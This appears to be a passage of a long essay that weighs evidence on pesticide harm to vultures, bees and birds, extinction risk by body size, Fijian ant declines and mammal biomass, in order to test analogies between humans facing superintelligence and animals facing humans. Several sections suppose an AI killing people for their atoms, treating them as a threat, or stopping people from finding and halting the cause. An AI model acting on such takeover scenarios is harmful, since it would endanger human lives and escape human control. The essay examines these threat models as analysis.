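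The estimate assumes that the two groups would have kept moving together if the vultures had lived. The death records also miss roughly half of all deaths. This would distort the result if registration had improved more in the vulture districts, so Frank and Sudarshan also allowed for separate trends in each state. Most of the comparison districts had lost some vultures too, which biases the estimate downward. EPIC India's *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse* lists supporting evidence, including more dogs and dirtier water in the affected districts and a sharp rise in rabies vaccine sales. The exact number is uncertain, but the link to public health seems well supported.

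Frank discusses an earlier example of people hurting themselves this way in a World Wildlife Fund podcast. In the middle of the twentieth century, China killed sparrows en masse because they ate grain, but sparrows also eat insects that damage crops, and the killing contributed to famine. Frank has also studied places in North America that lost many of their bats. Farmers there used more insecticide to kill the insects that the bats would have eaten, and this may have contributed to infant deaths.

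Brennan-Marquez expects people to protect bees because bees pollinate crops. Vultures were also useful to Indian farmers, but their usefulness didn't protect them. Nobody knew until 2004 that the drug diclofenac was killing them. Even now, a farmer who buys diclofenac gets all the benefit of treating the cow, while the risk of rabies falls on everyone in the area. Usefulness is weak protection when the person who could stop the harm doesn't know about it or suffers only a tiny part of it.

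### Insecticides in use now

The scientific dispute over modern insecticides has centred on neonicotinoids. Growers often coat seeds with them, and the plant carries the chemical into its leaves, where it kills pests, and into its pollen and nectar, where bees swallow it. Growers have no reason to want the bees dead and may need them to pollinate the crop.

*The environmental risks of neonicotinoid pesticides* describes a field experiment that Maj Rundlöf and colleagues ran in Sweden with eight pairs of oilseed rape fields. They randomly chose one field in each pair for treated seed. Solitary bees nested beside six of the eight untreated fields and none of the treated ones, and bumblebee colonies grew less beside the treated fields. According to the review, the sample is too small for firm conclusions. Still, if the treatment had made no difference, the chance of all six nesting sites being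 beside untreated fields would have been about 1 in 64.

*Review of field and monitoring studies* raises a different objection, that the Swedish result may apply mainly to spring-sown crops. Bees in the Swedish trial collected pollen with 6.6 to 23 nanograms of the insecticide per gram, compared with a maximum of 1.6 in a study of winter-sown rape. The treated seed also carried a second insecticide that the untreated seed lacked, so the trial tested a commercial product rather than a neonicotinoid alone. Rundlöf's team found no clear effect on honeybee colonies, which are much larger than bumblebee colonies and can replace lost workers.

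A longer study from England, *Impacts of neonicotinoid use on long-term population changes in wild bees*, compared sightings of 62 bee species over 18 years with where farmers had grown treated rape. Species were more likely to disappear from places with more of it, and the effect was three times as strong in the 34 species that feed on rape flowers as in the 28 that don't. Harm from the insecticide would explain that difference, though farms with more treated rape may have differed in other ways. The losses were typically small, and no species disappeared from the whole country.

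The field evidence is thinner for birds. Caspar Hallmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2014 that insect-eating birds in the Netherlands had declined faster where water contained more imidacloprid, a common neonicotinoid. They suspected that the birds had too few insects to eat, but they had found only a correlation, and the manufacturer disputed that it showed causation. In a 2019 study, Margaret Eng and colleagues tested direct poisoning by giving small doses to wild sparrows caught on migration in Canada. The birds lost weight, and those given the higher dose resumed migration several days later than untreated birds. The experiment shows that a realistic dose can harm a bird, but it doesn't show that many birds swallow one. The European Union banned outdoor use of three neonicotinoids in 2018, mainly because of the risk to bees.

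### Why no known species died out

Nobody has shown that DDT, diclofenac or the neonicotinoids drove any species extinct worldwide. Peregrines had the advantage of living on several continents, some with much less spraying than others. The white-backed vulture was in much greater danger. Declining by 48 per cent a year, a population of 5,000 would have fallen below ten within a decade, so the discovery of the cause and the bans that followed may well have saved the species.

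Self-interest played little part in this rescue. India banned veterinary diclofenac 18 years before Frank and Sudarshan published their estimate of the human deaths. The people who found the cause were looking for it because they cared about vultures. They worked on a project of the Peregrine Fund, a charity that began by breeding falcons to replace those lost to DDT. Farmers could also switch to meloxicam, which made sparing the vultures fairly cheap. With DDT the motives were more mixed, because Carson and others warned of dangers to people as well as to birds.

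Boat owners used tributyltin paint to keep barnacles off their hulls. Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci report that tiny amounts of tributyltin made female sea snails grow male organs and become sterile. Some local populations died out. In 1982, more than a decade after the first reports of harm, France became the first country to restrict the paint, primarily to protect its oyster industry.

Noticing the harm isn't always enough to stop it. Scientists know that a chemical from car tyres kills coho salmon when rain washes it into streams in the north-western United States, but neither the United States nor the European Union has banned the additive it comes from. Until 2004, farmers who used diclofenac didn't know what it did to vultures, which is different from not caring, but anyone who sells it for cattle today has less of an excuse.

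These cases are also a biased sample. Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci argue that scientists usually detect chemical harm only when it is severe and affects animals that people notice, such as vultures or salmon. Most species don't have a scientific name, and regulators typically test a chemical on a fish, an invertebrate and a plant. An insect as sensitive to some common chemical as vultures are to diclofenac could have died out without anyone noticing.

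## Body size and the kind of human pressure a species faces

Diclofenac did so much damage to vultures partly because a pair raises at most one chick a year. Birds that lay twenty eggs a year can replace much heavier losses. Larger species tend to breed more slowly, and body size also affects how people are likely to harm a species.

### Why size matters

Large animals usually breed slowly, so they have a low growth rate, the r of the harvesting models. They also need a lot of food, so a given area supports few of them, and a hunter who kills ten a year takes a bigger share of the population. Hunters also get more meat from them for the same effort. A hunter might spend a day stalking either a 200-kilogram antelope or a 2-kilogram one, but the larger provides a hundred times as much meat. Ripple, Abernethy and colleagues (2016), in *Bushmeat hunting and extinction risk to the world's mammals*,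 note that people who hunt for wild meat typically go after the larger species first, and that these species are the least able to withstand the losses.

A mouse or a small frog is seldom worth a day's hunting, but many small species live in only one small area. If a frog species lives in a single valley, one farmer can clear its whole habitat.

*Mechanisms of extinction in birds* (Bennett, Owens and colleagues, 2005) illustrates the difference in breeding with two birds. The California quail breeds in its first year and lays more than 20 eggs a year, but only a third of adults survive each year. The wandering albatross waits more than ten years to breed and then raises one chick every two years, but more than 98 per cent of adults survive each year.

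A quail population holds steady if about one egg in 15 becomes an adult. If one in ten does, the population grows by a third in a year, so it can recover quickly from a season of heavy hunting. Even if every chick lived to breed, an albatross population would grow by less than 10 per cent a year. Longline hooks that kill a small percentage of the adults each year can therefore push it into decline.

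### Two kinds of danger to birds

Threatened bird species are concentrated in certain families. Bennett and Owens simulated scattering the threatened species at random among 143 bird families, then compared the result with the real distribution. Some families had far more threatened species than chance would produce, including cranes (60 per cent of species threatened), penguins (59 per cent), and albatrosses and their relatives (48 per cent). Woodpeckers (5 per cent) and cuckoos (2 per cent) had far fewer.

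Large size and low fertility explained only a little of this. Owens and Bennett (2000), in *Ecological basis of extinction risk in birds*, tested whether different bird families were in danger for different reasons. They studied 95 families containing more than 1,000 threatened species, and looked separately at habitat loss and at human persecution or introduced predators. They treated persecution and predators as one threat because both add deaths that slow breeders can't replace.

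Bennett and colleagues give the results. A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference.

| Trait | Risk from habitat loss | Risk from persecution or introduced predators |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Higher in small birds (p = 0.004) | Higher in large birds (p = 0.02) |
| Time between generations, allowing for size | No clear link (p = 0.31) | Higher in slow breeders (p = 0.04) |
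| Breeding habitat | Higher in specialists (p = 0.01) | No clear link (p = 0.31) |

If a model assumes a single cause of extinction, the two opposite effects of size partly cancel out, which may be why earlier models did badly. According to the University of Queensland (2000), they accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in risk between species, while the new model accounted for 50 per cent of the variation in extinction patterns. But each trait is a weak predictor by itself. The test statistics imply that each significant link in the table accounts for only 4 to 9 per cent of the variation between families.

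Habitat loss affected 70 per cent of the species, persecution or predators affected 35 per cent, and roughly 27 per cent faced both. Only about a tenth faced persecution or predators without also losing habitat.

Owens and Bennett's results are good evidence that slow breeders are vulnerable to extra deaths. They can't show how many of those deaths people intended, mainly because the study pooled hunters, who kill on purpose, with rats and cats, whose victims die as a side effect of human activity.

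It is less clear why small birds suffer more from habitat loss. Bennett and colleagues suggest that small birds tend to be more specialised, and cite research in Costa Rica which found that small insect-eating birds were worse than large ones at crossing deforested land. Bennett and colleagues also report that Australia's threatened and extinct mainland birds used fewer than two kinds of feeding habitat on average, while its successful species used two or more. Australian parrots that were not threatened commonly fed in places people had altered, such as orchards and gardens.

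### The largest and smallest vertebrates

In *Extinction risk is most acute for the world's largest and smallest vertebrates* (2017), Ripple, Wolf and colleagues looked at 27,647 species, all the vertebrates on the Red List whose weight they could find or estimate. About 17 per cent were threatened. The risk was lowest at around 35 grams, a little more than a house sparrow weighs, and rose for both lighter and heavier species.

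Above 35 grams, each tenfold increase in weight raised the odds of being threatened by 27 per cent, while below 35 grams, each tenfold decrease raised them by 177 per cent. Odds are the ratio of threatened to unthreatened species, so if 17 species in every 100 are threatened, the odds are 17 to 83. Raising those odds by 27 per cent brings the threatened share to about 21 per cent, and raising them by 177 per cent brings it to about 36 per cent.

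The overall pattern doesn't hold for every group. Among mammals, birds, and sharks and their relatives, the risk simply rose with weight. The odds for mammals rose by 67 per cent with each tenfold increase in weight, so a one-tonne rhinoceros would have about 13 times the odds of a ten-gram shrew. The extra risk to very small species appeared among amphibians, reptiles and bony fish.

A species with ten times the range also had 77 per cent lower odds of being threatened. This result is partly circular, because a small range is one of the criteria for listing a species as threatened. The most important trait also varies by region. *Geography of current and future global mammal extinction risk* reports that the mammals most at risk because of their large bodies were concentrated in the Arctic, and those at risk because of their small ranges were concentrated in Southeast Asia.

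Large and small species faced different threats. Ripple's team had threat data for 4,418 of the threatened species. Harvesting (hunting, trapping and fishing) affected 90 per cent of those that weighed more than a kilogram. Harvesting was also the most common threat to the heaviest fifth of species in every class except amphibians. The lightest fifth mostly faced pollution, crop farming, logging and other damage to their habitat. *Hunting and persecution drive mammal declines in Iran* found the same division between large and small mammals.

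"Harvesting" includes the Red List codes for accidental catches and persecution as well as killing for use, so the 90 per cent is an upper limit on the share of species that people were killing for their bodies. The heaviest fifth of all the vertebrates starts at only 0.56 kilograms, roughly the weight of a large pigeon. The analysis also left out extinct species.

In 2019 Ripple and another team studied 292 of the largest species. They set the minimum weight at 100 kilograms for mammals and most fish, and at 40 kilograms for birds, reptiles and amphibians. Oregon State University reports that 171 of the 292 (59 per cent) were threatened, and that killing for meat or body parts was the biggest danger to nearly all those with known threats. Over the past 500 years, 2 per cent of such large species had died out, compared with 0.8 per cent of all vertebrates. Two per cent of roughly 300 species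 is only about six extinctions, so the comparison is not very precise.

### The loss of large mammals before 1500

People may have been wiping out large mammals long before they had guns. *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* (Andermann, Faurby and colleagues, 2020) lists 351 mammal species that have died out in the last 126,000 years. Only 80 of them, including Steller's sea cow, survived past 1500, so the usual counts, which start in that year, leave out more than three-quarters.

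The earlier losses fell mainly on groups with large bodies.

| Group | Species 126,000 years ago | Species now | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elephants and their relatives | 17 | 2 | 88% |
| Sloths and anteaters | 34 | 10 | 71% |
| Horses, rhinos and tapirs | 29 | 16 | 45% |
| Primates | 430 | 407 | 5% |
| Rodents | 2,271 | 2,197 | 3% |
| Bats | 1,153 | 1,140 | 1% |

Extinctions among elephants and their relatives sped up at some point in the last 25,000 years. Primates and rodents, which are mostly much smaller, came under more pressure only later. Andermann and colleagues think this later rise probably came from people clearing land rather than hunting.

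Scientists have argued for decades about what killed the large mammals. Some blame hunters. Others blame the climate swings of the ice ages and argue that archaeologists have found too little evidence of people hunting the extinct species, at least across whole continents. Several studies have concluded that people and climate together caused the extinctions.

To test these explanations, Andermann's team simulated the number of mammal species over time, letting the extinction rate vary with one variable at a time. They scored each simulation by subtracting its average percentage error from 100. The simulation based on human population scored 96 per cent, and the one based on the area of land people occupied scored 97. The one based on global temperature scored 64, not significantly better than a simulation with a constant extinction rate, which scored 59.

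The score for human population is weaker evidence than it looks, because human numbers and extinctions both rose towards the present, and anything else that rose in the same way would probably have scored well. Human population is also a proxy for burning and land clearing, not just hunting, so even a perfect score would not show that people killed the animals deliberately.

The timing on different continents is better evidence that people were responsible. Extinctions increased in Australia between about 65,000 and 44,000 years ago, and in North America between about 21,000 and 11,000 years ago. Both periods overlap with the arrival of people. A worldwide change in climate should have affected both continents at the same time. The Australian date is less certain, because the data also supported a model in which extinctions there increased only in the last few centuries. The team used a single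 temperature curve for the whole world, so they could not rule out that local changes in climate also contributed.

Africa lost only about 1.5 per cent of its endemic mammal species, compared with 12 per cent in Australia. A common explanation is that African mammals had evolved alongside human ancestors for millions of years and had adapted to them as predators, while Australian mammals had not. If so, Brennan-Marquez's hopes for coexistence may depend on whether the stronger party becomes dangerous slowly enough for the weaker one to adapt.

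### Where humans would fall

An adult human weighs perhaps 60 or 70 kilograms, which is more than the great majority of vertebrates but below the 100-kilogram threshold for large mammals in Ripple's 2019 study. People also breed slowly, usually having one child at a time and taking well over a decade to mature. The world's population has never grown much faster than 2 per cent a year. Humans resemble the animals that people hunt and fish in both size and breeding rate.

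This is awkward for Torres and Brennan-Marquez, who argue from small animals. Among vertebrates, at least, small species are mostly in danger from the side effects of activities such as farming, while large ones are mostly in danger from hunting and fishing. The studies of living species didn't cover invertebrates, so they can't show whether the same holds for ants.

Humans differ from most threatened large animals in other ways. They live on every continent, eat almost anything, and do well in places people have altered. Judging by the evidence on ranges and specialisation, they should be among the hardest species to wipe out through habitat loss.

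There are also more than eight billion people, but large numbers protect a species less than one might expect. The passenger pigeon also numbered in the billions before it went extinct. If something killed 10 per cent of people every year and the population could otherwise grow by 4 per cent, the population would fall from eight billion to a thousand in about 250 years. Large numbers mainly give a species more time. People would have much longer to find the cause and stop it than scientists had with India's vultures, unless the cause was an AI that could prevent them from doing so.

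### What depends on being eaten

The demand for meat is a large part of why big animals are in danger. In their 2016 study, Ripple and colleagues identified 301 threatened land mammals for which hunting was a primary threat, and people hunted 285 of them for meat. The share of mammals threatened by hunting rose with weight, to nearly 60 per cent of those above a tonne. The figure for meat is high partly because the researchers were looking for species hunted for food or medicine, and they left out elephants because poachers mostly want the ivory. But this selection doesn't explain why the threat rose with weight.

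A superintelligence would have no use for meat. The AI Yudkowsky describes would kill people for their atoms. A hunter values an antelope because meat is hard to find, but most of the atoms in a person are also common in rock, air and water. Such an AI might take bodies along with everything else, but it would have no reason to start with the large ones.

If an AI killed people gradually, humans' slow breeding would matter whatever the AI's goals were, just as it matters for albatrosses, which fishing crews catch by accident. The human birth rate would make no difference if an AI killed everyone within a week.

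People also kill large animals that get in their way. *Analysis of differences and commonalities in wildlife hunting* compared protected areas in Africa and Europe, counting snaring, shooting and poisoning as illegal hunting. It found that this killing threatened herbivores more in Africa and predators more in Europe. Few Europeans eat wolves or eagles, so people presumably killed many of these predators to get rid of them. Predators also seemed more likely to be at risk where their numbers had recently grown, although the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. The killing of predators is the part of the pattern that best fits Levin's argument, because an AI could see people as a threat without wanting anything from their bodies.

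## What has happened to ants and other insects

Builders destroy ant colonies, but it is less clear whether people have wiped out whole species of ant or done much damage to ants as a group. People who compare humans facing superintelligence to ants tend to conflate these losses, even though ants as a group could survive the extinction of thousands of species.

### The number of ants

Most earlier estimates of the number of ants started with a guess at how many insects there are and assumed that ants made up a fixed share of them. *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (Schultheiss, Nooten and colleagues, 2022) instead uses 489 studies in which researchers counted ants in the field.

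Most of the calculation uses counts of ants in leaf litter. Researchers gather the dead leaves from a measured patch of ground and extract the ants. The team averaged the number per square metre for each broad type of environment, such as tropical moist forest or savanna, and multiplied each average by the area that type covers. This gave about 3 quadrillion ants on the ground (a quadrillion is a million billion). For ants in trees, the team had only 24 studies, in which researchers blew insecticide into the canopy and collected whatever fell.

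Both methods miss the ants that stay in the nest. The team assumed that 22 per cent of a colony forages, so they multiplied their estimate by about 4.5 and got 20 quadrillion ants, or 2.5 million for every person. At 0.62 milligrams of carbon each, these ants contain about 12 million tonnes of carbon. That is a fifth as much as all humans contain, and more than wild birds and mammals combined.

Nearly four-fifths of these ants were therefore never sampled. If 44 per cent of a colony foraged, the total would halve. Schultheiss and colleagues still think their figure is too low, because they left out underground ants and northern forests and had very little data from central Africa. Fayle and Klimes (2022), in *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance*, agree that it is probably low. At one site, fogging every layer of the canopy yielded 806 ants per square metre, while fogging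 from the ground yielded 40. But Fayle and Klimes also say the figure might be too high, because ant researchers probably prefer undisturbed places and people have altered 55 per cent of the world's ice-free land.

A separate estimate is similar. Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023) estimate in *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* that soil arthropods have a total dry weight of about 200 million tonnes, of which ants make up about a tenth. Roughly half of the ants' dry weight would be carbon, or about 10 million tonnes.

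Ants are still abundant, but a single count doesn't show a trend. There might have been twice as many before people began farming. The total also doesn't show how individual species are doing, since a few very common ones could make up for many that have become rare.

### Fiji's ants since people arrived

Hardly anyone monitored insects before the last century, so Liu, Sarnat and colleagues (2025) used DNA to infer what had happened to the ants of Fiji. For *Genomic signatures indicate biodiversity loss in an endemic island ant fauna*, they sequenced more than 4,000 museum specimens, most collected in the past decade or so.

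Krywko (2025), in *Fiji's ants might be the canary in the coal mine*, explains how the team estimated a species' past numbers from the variation within it, as in the passenger pigeon studies. The DNA had broken into pieces, so the team compared short stretches from the same places in each ant's genome. They then simulated possible population histories spanning thousands of years and kept those that best matched the variation in the real ants.

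People reached Fiji about 3,000 years ago. Since then, 79 per cent of the 88 ant species found only there have declined, and the decline has sped up in the last 300 years. Ants that people brought in recently have multiplied, and species that are widespread across the Pacific generally have too, according to Beckwith in *Revealed*, a summary from the publisher of *Science*.

The best predictor of a species' decline was its sensitivity to habitat disturbance. Most of the endemic ants live in intact forest at high elevation. The first settlers cut and burned forest to make farms. In the nineteenth century, sandalwood traders connected the islands to world trade and brought fire ants, which do well on lawns and cleared fields. The team can't say exactly what caused the declines, but Evan Economo, one of its senior members, thinks introduced ants are probably part of the reason, according to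 the University of Maryland's *New Study Shows Island Ant Communities in Sharp Decline*. Whichever cause mattered more, the ants seem to have been killed as a side effect of farming and trade.

Some of the decline might have happened without people. Under the taxon cycle theory, a species that reaches an island spreads, then becomes specialised, and eventually declines. In *Genomic and phenomic analysis of island ant community assembly* (2020), Darwell, Fischer and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the later study, interpreted the history of one group of Fijian ants in this way. They also found a few endemic species that were expanding, including one that had colonised the Cook Islands.

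A natural cycle doesn't explain very well why so many species declined faster in the same 300 years. *Genomics Reveal Population Crash and Range Contraction in Elusive Fijian Hylaeus Bees* estimates that the effective population of another Fijian insect, a bee that lives in the forest canopy, has fallen by about 99 per cent since European colonisation (with a range of 82 to 99.9 per cent). Both results depend on models of past populations, which can mislead, as the dispute over the passenger pigeon's DNA shows. But people are the most likely explanation for most of the recent decline.

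The study shows that species declined, not that they went extinct. It also couldn't have detected early extinctions, because an ant species that died out in 1850 would not be among specimens collected in the past decade or so. The 79 per cent figure covers only endemic species that survived long enough to be collected.

### Why a short list of extinct ants proves little

*Ant systematics past present and future* (2025) counts about 14,260 living ant species with valid names. The true number may be up to three times as high, according to Senckenberg's *Ants Worldwide*. Only 141 ant species, about 1 per cent of those named, are on the Red List, according to an undated count in AntWiki's *Conservation status*.

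Suppose 100 named ant species had died out since 1500. If assessors had chosen species at random, they would have assessed about one of them. Before listing it as Extinct, they would have had to search its whole range thoroughly, and few people know how to search for a rare ant.

The list is growing slowly. According to IUCN (2024), its Ant Specialist Group had 14 members in 2023 and planned to assess 50 more species between 2021 and 2025. By the end of 2023 it had assessed or begun to review 29. At ten species a year, the group would need about 1,400 years to assess the remaining named ant species.

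Assessors also haven't chosen ant species at random. *Further records of social parasitic ants in Europe* reports that 17 of the 18 Bulgarian ants on the Red List are social parasites, which depend on the colonies of other ants. These species are often rare, so the share of listed ants that are threatened can't be used to estimate the share of all ants that are.

National lists have gaps too, even in countries with many ant specialists. Austria's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, drew on 58,548 records for its *Rote Liste der Ameisen (Hymenoptera, Formicidae) Österreichs* (2024), but most came from the last 30 years, too short a period for a proper analysis of trends. The European Red List included no ants in October 2021, according to *Challenges and a call to action for protecting European red wood ants*.

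### Evidence from other insects

Better records exist for some other insects. In 2017 Caspar Hallmann and colleagues reported that the weight of flying insects caught in 63 German nature reserves had fallen by 76 per cent in 27 years. They used the same kind of tent-shaped trap throughout but sampled most reserves in only one year, so much of the trend comes from comparing different places. Worker ants don't fly, so we can learn little about them from these traps.

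In Hallmann's analysis, changes in land use and weather didn't explain the decline. Jörg Müller and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2023 with more detailed weather records and concluded that unusual weather could account for it. If they are right, the insects might recover in years with better weather, whereas insects that have lost their habitat would not.

In 2020 Roel van Klink and colleagues combined 166 long-term surveys and found that insects on land had declined by about 9 per cent a decade, or a quarter over 30 years. Freshwater insects had increased by about 11 per cent a decade, possibly because rivers had become cleaner. Marion Desquilbet and colleagues objected to how the team had selected and analysed the surveys. Also in 2020, Michael Crossley and colleagues found no overall decline in insects at long-term research sites in the United States.

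In one of the largest recent syntheses of insect surveys, Collin Edwards and colleagues (2025) combined more than 76,000 surveys of butterflies in the United States and found that total numbers fell by 22 per cent between 2000 and 2020. Butterflies have far better records than ants or flies because they attract volunteers who can identify them.

More alarmingly, a 2019 review co-written by the ecologist Francisco Sánchez-Bayo found that 40 per cent of insect species were threatened with extinction. Mongabay's *Novel DNA research shows massive native ant decline over hundreds of years* (2026) repeats the figure. But the review drew on papers found by searching for a form of the word "decline", so it was likely to miss studies of insects that were stable or increasing.

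Long-running surveys also come mainly from Europe and North America, but Schultheiss and colleagues found that 61 per cent of ground-foraging ants live in tropical moist forests and savannas. And researchers may start counting where insects are plentiful, so numbers will tend to fall afterwards even if nothing is wrong.

The causes are just as hard to establish. Christopher Halsch and colleagues (2025) compared about 175 reviews of insect decline and found hundreds of suggested causes, of which intensive farming was mentioned most often. But the cause mentioned most often may not do the most harm. Insecticides are unusual among the suggested causes because farmers use them to kill insects, though usually not the ones conservationists worry about.

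Insects on land are probably declining in many of the places where people have studied them. This is weak evidence about ants as a group and almost no evidence of how many species have gone extinct.

### Ants that people kill on purpose

Unlike Torres's builders, who have nothing against ants, many householders kill them deliberately, putting out poison in kitchens and on lawns to get rid of them. Some probably enjoy it, so hostility may also play a small part.

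In 1957 the United States began a campaign to eradicate imported fire ants from its southern states, partly by spreading insecticide from aircraft. The campaign killed a lot of other wildlife, but the fire ants kept spreading.

Fire ants seem to have gained more from lawns and cleared land than they have lost to poison. People have done far more harm to Fiji's forest ants, which most people have never noticed. This fits poorly with Levin's argument that the strong exterminate whatever resists them. People were much more powerful than fire ants and wanted to exterminate them, but couldn't reach enough of the colonies. A superintelligence might be better at exterminating what resists it.

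### Which loss each argument needs

One drowned colony is enough to support Hawking's point about malice. Torres is writing about human extinction, so he needs an example of side effects wiping out a whole species of ant, preferably a widespread one. The Fijian ants come closest. Their history suggests that side effects can shrink the populations of most endemic species in a place, but those species live in one group of islands and survived at least until recently. The Pacific snails that died out after people introduced the rosy wolfsnail would be a better example for Torres than ants. Some ants survive even in suburbs. Schultheiss and colleagues found that traps in urban green spaces caught about a sixth as many ants as traps in savannas, although differences in climate probably explain some of the gap.

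Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends less on what has happened to ants, because no builder has ever wanted all the land on Earth. The survival of ants isn't reassuring if their premises about a superintelligence's goals and power are right, and the loss of some Fijian ants wouldn't make the argument sound if those premises are wrong.

Ants as a group could lose nine species out of ten and still number in the quadrillions if the remaining species multiplied. Humanity is a single species, so no other species could make up for its loss. People who find the comparison reassuring often point out that ants are doing fine, but they usually mean ants as a group. The widespread ants that have increased in Fiji would support their view better, because humans also live almost everywhere and tolerate disturbed land.

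### Why ants persist

One explanation for ants' survival, which comes up in online discussions of AI risk, is that people need much of what ants need, so ants survive even though hardly anyone cares about them. A colony can live in a small patch of forest, meadow or garden, all of which people keep for their own reasons. Ants also eat some of the food people grow.

People need breathable air, fresh water and soil that can grow plants, and so do ants. Some versions of this explanation say that people keep forests for the oxygen, which is a poor example because a mature forest uses up about as much oxygen as it produces. The results from Fiji fit the shared-needs explanation fairly well. Ants that can live on farmland and in towns have held steady or increased, while those that need undisturbed forest have mostly declined.

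People have a strong reason to prevent a drop in oxygen or a poisonous rain, because either would kill them as well as ants. Machines might be able to tolerate both, in which case they would not share that reason. People are also easier to harm than ants in one respect, because billions of them depend on farms and transport that run on fuel and electricity. If machines took the best sources of energy and left people with firewood, most people would starve, while an ant colony in a meadow would hardly be affected.

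Optimists answer that a superintelligence might want different resources from people, just as someone who puts solar panels on a roof takes nothing that ants need. They add that leaving things alone is often easier than replacing them. But people leave most anthills alone partly because they have nothing better to do with the ground. If solar panels or computers became valuable enough, people would build them on more of that ground, and a more capable economy would presumably find even more uses for it.

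Both sides appeal to shared needs, which can help or harm the weaker party. If two parties want the same land, one may lose it, but if both need the same air, the stronger one protects the other by keeping the air breathable for itself. Ants compete with people for land but also benefit from conditions that people maintain. An AI would protect humans in this way only while it depended on people, or on an environment in which people could live.

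## The weight of humans, livestock and wild animals

Humans and their livestock weigh far more than all wild mammals put together. Science News Explores' *Life on Earth is mostly green* puts non-wild animals at about 96 per cent of the world's mammals by weight. People often quote the ratio to show how thoroughly humans have crowded out other animals. But most of the weight that wild mammals have lost since 1850 was in the sea, where whalers killed them for meat and oil, so the ratio is not simply a measure of livestock replacing wild animals in their habitat.

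### How researchers weigh the world's mammals

Researchers estimate the biomass of a species by multiplying the number of individuals by their average weight. Human biomass is easy to estimate. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) multiplies 7.95 billion people by an average weight of 50 kilograms, children included, to get 398 million tonnes. Livestock biomass is also fairly simple to estimate, because the United Nations publishes livestock numbers.

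Few wild species have population totals. Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass of wild mammals*, used the totals that exist to build a model that predicts the rest from traits such as body size, range and place in the food chain. According to Our World in Data's *Just ten species make up almost half the weight of all wild* (2025), they had totals for 392 species, nearly all from the Red List. Those species were only 6 per cent of the species in the analysis but made up 55 per cent of the estimated weight.

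The estimates were about 20 million tonnes for wild land mammals (range 13 to 38) and 40 million for wild marine mammals (20 to 80), compared with 630 million for livestock and 390 million for humans.

Luca Santini and colleagues objected that the Red List totals were unsuitable for this purpose. They preferred to multiply the density of animals measured in local studies by the size of each species' range. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, repeated that calculation and got 55 million tonnes for just 158 species. But the calculation also implied that eastern grey kangaroos outnumber people in Australia by 20 to 1, and that there are ten times as many blue wildebeest as experts have estimated. Researchers tend to study a species where it is common, so local densities are probably too high for a whole range. The reply's case against the alternative method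 is convincing, though this doesn't make the Red List totals precise.

### Wet mass and carbon mass

Greenspoon and colleagues reported wet mass, the weight of the living animal including its water. Other studies count only the carbon, because some organisms contain much more water than others. A mammal is about 70 per cent water, and roughly half of the dry remainder is carbon, so carbon makes up about 15 per cent of its living weight. Our World in Data divides wet mass by six, which gives nearly the same answer. A 60-kilogram person contains 9 or 10 kilograms of carbon.

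*The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimated that humans contain about 60 million tonnes of carbon, livestock 100 million and wild mammals 7 million. Multiplying by six gives wet masses of 360, 600 and 42 million tonnes. The figures for humans and livestock are close to the 2023 ones, but the figure for wild mammals is well below the 2023 figure of 60 million tonnes.

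The gap arises because the later study has a higher estimate for wild mammals, mostly for marine mammals. Bar-On and colleagues' figure for marine mammals is 4 million tonnes of carbon, which converts to 24 million tonnes of wet mass, while the later study's figure is 40 million. The difference in units doesn't contribute to the gap, because the same conversion factor applies to all mammals and leaves their shares unchanged. The popular figure of 96 per cent comes from the older estimate.

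Comparisons go wrong when people mix body weight with carbon mass. The world's ants contain about 12 million tonnes of carbon. Wild mammals weigh about 60 million tonnes, but they contain about 10 million tonnes of carbon, slightly less than the ants.

### The wild share with and without the sea

With marine mammals included, the 2023 estimates give a wild share of

60 / (60 + 630 + 390) ≈ 5.6%.

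On land alone, it is

20 / (20 + 630 + 390) ≈ 1.9%.

Wild animals make up 6 per cent of mammals by weight, or 2 per cent if whales are excluded. Pets make little difference to either percentage, although the world's dogs weigh about as much as all its wild land mammals.

Some press accounts confuse other comparisons. Pinnock (2025), in *New research highlights dramatic decline in global biomass of wild mammals*, writes that humans and livestock outweigh wild mammals by about ten to one, but that is the ratio for livestock alone. With humans included, the ratio is 17 to one.

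The total weight of wild mammals is very uncertain, but this doesn't change the basic result. Even Santini's method, which gives 55 million tonnes for 158 species, would put those species at only about 5 per cent of the weight of all mammals on land, including humans and livestock.

### Poultry and wild birds

Domestic birds also outweigh wild ones, but the size of the gap is much less certain. Bar-On and colleagues estimated that poultry contain about 5 million tonnes of carbon and wild birds about 2 million.

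They estimated the mass of wild birds in two ways. The first multiplied about 300 billion birds by an average weight of 80 grams, giving 24 million tonnes of wet mass. The second extrapolated from the weights and densities of about 900 species to all the rest, giving 5 million tonnes. They took the geometric mean, √(24 × 5) ≈ 11 million tonnes. Poultry weigh about 30 million tonnes, so wild birds could make up 14 to 44 per cent of total bird mass. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* (Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 2025) uses a lower figure of about 3 million tonnes, which would reduce wild birds' share to 9 per cent.

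Farmers keep about 22.7 billion chickens at any one time, according to *The broiler chicken as a signal of a human reconfigured biosphere*, while the most abundant wild bird, the red-billed quelea, numbers about 1.5 billion. All wild birds together probably still outnumber chickens. One recent estimate put their number at 50 billion, with a range of 3.9 billion to 2.1 trillion.

### Changes since 1850

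*The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon, Ramot and colleagues, 2025) estimates how the total weight of mammals has changed over time, which a ratio for one year can't show. In the 1850s wild mammals weighed nearly 200 million tonnes, about as much as humans and their domestic mammals combined. Wild mammals now weigh less than half that, while humans and domestic mammals together weigh about 1,100 million tonnes.

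The table breaks down these totals by group. The marine figures come from the Weizmann Institute, where several of the researchers work, and the figures for land mammals and humans come from Pinnock. Subtraction gives the figures for domestic mammals.

| Group | About 1850 (million tonnes) | Now (million tonnes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild marine mammals | 130 | 40 | −90 |
| Wild land mammals | 50 | 20 | −30 |
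| Humans | 50 | 420 | +370 |
| Domestic mammals | 150 | 680 | +530 |

Wild mammals lost about 120 million tonnes, of which 90 million, or three-quarters, was at sea.

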